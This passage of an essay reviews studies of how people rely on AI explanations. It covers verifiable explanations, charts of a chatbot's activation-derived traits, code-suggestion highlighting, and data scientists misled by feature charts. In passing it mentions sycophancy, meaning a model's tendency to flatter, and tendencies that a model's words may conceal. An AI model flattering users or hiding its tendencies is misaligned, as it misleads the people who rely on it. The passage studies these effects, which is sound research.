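Most of the unsuccessful explanations described which features had influenced the model, so they addressed what caused its answers. The five successes involved mazes, quiz trivia, questions about facts in Wikipedia, and two sets of multiple-choice questions with interactive explanations. According to Fok and Weld, checking an answer took people less work than finding one in all five.

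The pattern is impressive, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, and the studies' results were already public. In two of the tasks, people answered multiple-choice questions about long texts and were shown written arguments from the AI. Fok and Weld counted those arguments as verifiable only where they were interactive, which is also where people succeeded. People may well have succeeded because they could ask for more detail, but the pattern would be more convincing if someone had classified the explanations before seeing the results.

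### Results that fit the theory badly

Some later findings are what Fok and Weld would expect. People were less likely to accept wrong answers when they could check them, either by dividing 213 by 430 to refute the claim about Brazil or by following a link to look the answer up.

But when Kim and colleagues added an explanation to the sources, acceptance of wrong answers rose from 68.2% to 76.9%. Participants could still check the answer just as easily through the links, but slightly fewer clicked them, perhaps because the explanation had already satisfied them. So people don't necessarily verify an answer just because they can. Fok and Weld acknowledge that people vary in their willingness to engage with an explanation, but their theory does not predict that a persuasive explanation will undo part of the benefit of a verifiable one.

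Palod and colleagues chose problems whose answers participants would not be able to verify, yet some explanations seem to have helped. On problems that participants said they did not know how to solve, they judged 46.7% of answers correctly when they saw only the answer, 56.7% with arguments for and against, and 58.9% with the full reasoning. Fok and Weld could reply that verification is a matter of degree, and that a student who cannot solve a physics problem may still notice a suspicious step. This is plausible, but if we take any explanation that helped to have allowed some verification, no result could count against their theory. A proper test would measure how well people can check an explanation separately from how well they judge the answer.

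Another approach is to hide the AI's answer so that people cannot simply adopt it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared this with showing people the model's two most likely answers. Seeing the two answers improved people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right, but by only 5.3 points, which could be chance, on those it got wrong. Having people work on smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answers avoided this imbalance, but mainly because they lost the benefit of its correct answers. On the questions the model got right, they were 25.1 points less accurate than people who saw its two answers, and slightly less accurate than people with no help.

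### Showing users a model's internal states

*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides remedies for overreliance into those that encourage people to consider the evidence themselves and those that help them understand the AI system and its reliability. Displays of a model's internal states are in the second group, and researchers have only recently tested them on ordinary users.

In *Neural Transparency* (2025), 80 people wrote instructions for a chatbot meant to give emotional support. About half of them saw a circular chart of traits such as empathy and sycophancy (a tendency to flatter), which the researchers had calculated from a small model's activations. These people rated the chart's helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and reported more trust in their chatbot than the other group did (5.60 against 5.13). But they revised their instructions no more often than the other group, ended up with chatbots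 similar to that group's, and felt no better able to predict unintended behaviour.

The evidence that the chart increased trust is fairly weak, because the change in trust from before to after the chat did not differ significantly between the groups. If the effect is real, people gained trust without getting measurably better at using the chatbot. Of the traits in the chart, the tendency to hallucinate is the most closely related to whether answers are right, but its score was the least accurate in the researchers' own checks.

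*Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports better results with 246 people. Participants chatted with a model for ten minutes and then rated it on six traits. Some saw no chart, some a fixed chart, and some a chart that changed with every message. Those with a chart gave ratings closer to the scores calculated from the model's activations, by about a third of a standard deviation, and the changing chart worked better than the fixed one. People without a chart became more confident that they could predict the model's behaviour, while those with a chart did not, so technical detail does not always make people overconfident.

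The study judged participants' ratings by how closely they matched the model's internal scores, which is a questionable standard. One participant asked the chatbot for advice on making friends, found it "very kind and empathetic", and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy. The model's internal score for empathy averaged −0.38 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the study treats this rating as a large error. Karny and colleagues argue that activations can reveal tendencies that a model's words conceal, but if the replies were kind, the participant was right about them. The researchers had checked the scores against levels of each trait that they wrote into test instructions, but this does not establish that the scores measured this conversation better than the participant did.

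The study in effect used a diagnostic as the standard of correctness. Seeing the scores moved people's judgments closer to them, which is useful if the scores are accurate and harmful if they are not. Neither study had participants judge whether a chatbot's statements were true.

An older experiment, described in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, 2023), tested whether an internal signal helped 30 programmers use code suggestions from an AI. One display highlighted the tokens to which the model had given the lowest probability. Another highlighted the tokens that a separate method predicted programmers were most likely to edit. Programmers reached solutions faster with the highlights of likely edits, according to *Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025). This makes sense, because programmers wanted to know what they would have to fix, and the model's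 probabilities were only an indirect sign of that. A token can be improbable merely because there are several good ways to write the same line.

Spitzer and colleagues also point out that an explanation can be wrong even when the advice is right. In their experiment, 136 people identified birds with an AI's help, and faulty explanations affected both how they relied on the AI and how well they did. Someone who rejects a correct answer because of a bad explanation makes the opposite mistake from most of those described so far.

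### Data scientists and misleading charts

Fok and Weld limit their theory to decisions about single cases, and suggest that explanations of a model's reasoning may be more useful to people debugging the model. Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested such people in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), watching 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each data scientist had one of two popular tools that chart how much each feature contributes to the predictions. One tool used the same general kind of readable model that had revealed the asthma rule.

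The researchers had planted problems in the data. For example, they changed the recorded age of 10% of the high earners to 38, so the charts contained an odd spike at that age. Only four of the 11 data scientists noticed that something was wrong. One who saw the spike said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The same person also said the tool was "very transparent, and that makes me trust it more". On average, the data scientists found 2.5 of the six problems, but rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

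Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable than those who saw accurate charts, but the two groups rated it about equally ready to deploy. Across all groups, roughly two thirds gave it a favourable rating. More experienced data scientists were less likely to approve a model with nonsensical charts. The readable model's charts were easier to interpret correctly than the other tool's.

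Many participants based their ratings on intuition and past experience. Others took the charts at face value and planned to use them to persuade a customer that the model was ready. This suggests how a diagnostic could also mislead an organization. A manager who cannot read the chart may take it as a sign that someone understands the model, and see little reason to keep paying for checks on its results. That last step is conjecture, since these experiments tested individuals and did not follow organizations over time.

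The danger would be greatest where the chart is accurate and looks sensible. This would happen if the pneumonia model had given patients with asthma a slightly higher risk than patients without it. A hospital that used such a model to decide whom to admit would have to follow up the patients it sent home to learn how many of those with asthma were dying.
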